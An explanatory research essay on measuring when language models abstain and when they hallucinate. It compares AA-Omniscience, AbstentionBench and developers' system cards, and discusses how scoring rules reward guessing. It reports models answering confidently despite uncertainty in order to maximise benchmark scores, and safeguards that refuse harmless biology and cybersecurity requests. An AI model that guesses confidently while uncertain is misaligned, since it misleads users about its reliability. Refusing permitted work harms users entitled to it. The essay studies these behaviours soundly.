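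Rates also differ between generations of models. In the spring, karozieminski listed 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The change in questions could explain part of the difference between the older Gemini model and Carbon. Removing questions that a model got right lowers its accuracy and net score but doesn't change its rate. Removing questions it got wrong or skipped can move the rate either way.

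### Developers' system cards

Developers publish similar comparisons when they release models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions without search, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more wrong answers. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. A lower threshold for answering would produce this pattern even if the model's confidence signal were unchanged.

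Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports slightly more factual hallucinations than for Opus 4.8, despite higher overall accuracy. It also reports that Opus 5 gave confident answers surprisingly often when it was uncertain. This second finding reflects the gap between knowledge of errors and willingness to abstain more directly than a count of wrong answers does, because it compares the model's answers with evidence of its uncertainty. Its strength depends on how well Anthropic could detect that uncertainty.

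### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. It groups the questions that call for abstention into six types: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective answers, missing context and unclear intent. Some of the mathematics and science questions are copies of ordinary problems with everything before the final question deleted.

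Their main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Larger Llama models were hardly better than smaller ones. Jackson and colleagues similarly found that larger models knew more facts but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were trained from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science. Giving s1.1 a longer reasoning budget raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

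Models often expressed doubt in their reasoning text before giving a definite answer. This may partly reflect the gap between knowledge and behaviour, but some of the doubt was a habit of reasoning and a poor guide to whether a question had an answer. Counting doubt in the reasoning as abstention lowered precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. The drop was largest in models such as s1.1, whose training encourages them to write "Wait" and criticize their own work.

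The 24% figure comes from two pairs of models that are now well behind the frontier. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. That agreement was measured on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models, so the judge's accuracy on the reasoning models is less certain. Most of the benchmark's labels concern whether a question can be answered, so it provides little evidence about whether models recognize their errors on questions that do have answers.

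### The case against all-or-nothing scoring

Kalai and three colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* why models might keep guessing. They begin with the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. They expect that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model will make up at least about 20% of birthdays after this stage.

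Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. But when wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to prefer a model that always guesses when unsure over an otherwise identical one that abstains.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that extra hallucination tests will help much while most major benchmarks still reward guessing. They want those benchmarks to state a confidence threshold and a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. One of their examples mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, where their formula gives 3.

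The mathematics shows what a model should do to maximize its score, but not that benchmark scoring caused any particular model's behaviour. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* adds other possible causes, including human feedback that rewards confident replies and fine-tuning that sharpens a model's probabilities. Benchmarks also can't explain why Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 behave so differently, since their developers' models are ranked on much the same leaderboards. Even if the incentive is real, developers can evidently train against it.

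Training experiments support the argument more directly. The developers of the Tülu 3 models released a version from each stage of training, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the reverse effect from moderate rewards for abstaining, which significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Rewards during training can therefore change how often a model abstains, as the argument requires, but these experiments do not show how much leaderboards influence the rewards that developers choose.

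Kalai and colleagues argue that access to search would not eliminate the problem, because all-or-nothing scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to settle the question. They acknowledge that their three categories of correct, wrong and "I don't know" are too crude, because errors differ in seriousness and a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question.

Because the first version of AA-Omniscience deducted points for wrong answers, a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth of 36 with a score of zero. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer. That would lower the answering threshold from 50% to 33% and bring Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon almost level, at about 57 and 56 points. The apparent reliability of the two models relative to each other depends on the size of a penalty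 that their prompts did not mention.

At least one benchmark has become stricter about false statements. Version 1.1 of Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, which could be a single invented citation, even if the document meets every other requirement. The new rule doesn't by itself reward admitting uncertainty, and a model still loses nothing by guessing on a task it would fail anyway.

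### Prompts, tools, refusals and graders

Abstention rates depend heavily on the instructions. The AA-Omniscience prompt encourages models to admit ignorance, so its rates probably understate how often the same models guess without that encouragement. It also asks for only the answer, which discourages the hedging a user might see in ordinary conversation. On AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found a clearer drawback in a 50-question test. When told to abstain if appropriate, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered a question they should have declined, but they also declined 10% of the answerable ones.

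Search tools also change the wrong-answer rate. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) cites OpenAI's figures that up to 5.8% of responses contained incorrect information with browsing and 10.9% without. These figures aren't comparable with AA-Omniscience's rates, because they are shares of all responses and come from different questions. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 uses real conversations that users had flagged, as thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5*, and these can be much harder than ordinary use.

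The AA-Omniscience grader counts any refusal as "not attempted", including one made for safety reasons, so some abstentions have nothing to do with uncertainty. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable's safeguards block some harmless requests in biology and cybersecurity. If those safeguards blocked questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong, Fable would have a lower hallucination rate than Mythos even though both have the same knowledge.

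Hedged answers are another source of disagreement. In one example from the AA-Omniscience grading instructions, the question is who proposed a philosophical thought experiment. The model says it doesn't know, then offers two names, one of them correct, and the grader must mark this as not attempted. The instructions also count "1.5" as wrong when the expected software version is "1.5.0", although the paper defines a nearly complete answer with too little detail as partly correct. AbstentionBench defines abstention more broadly, including caveats and partial answers, so a best guess with a warning might count as an answer on one test and an abstention on the other.

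Changing the grader can also change the scores of the same models. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks, and reported slightly higher scores as a result.

### Adding confidence and forced answers

To measure the gap, a benchmark of this kind must also collect a confidence signal for every question and a forced answer to every question the model abstains on.

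If researchers made a model answer the questions it skipped, they could grade those answers. With a confidence signal for each question, they could also compare the model's choices about when to abstain with a confidence cut-off set so that the same share of questions is answered.

The forced answers and confidence signals should come from a first run with no option to abstain, as in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. A second run can then use the usual benchmark prompt, with a check for answers that changed between runs. If a company doesn't expose token probabilities, agreement between sampled answers is a safer substitute than stated confidence, which can hide the gap.

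Claude Fable 5.1 answered 22% of all questions wrongly, and measuring its confidence in each answer would show whether most of those errors were low-confidence answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 63% of the questions and got about 5% of the total wrong. If withholding Fable's low-confidence answers could produce similar figures, Fable would already have the information it needed to avoid most of its errors, and the two models would differ mainly in their willingness to abstain.
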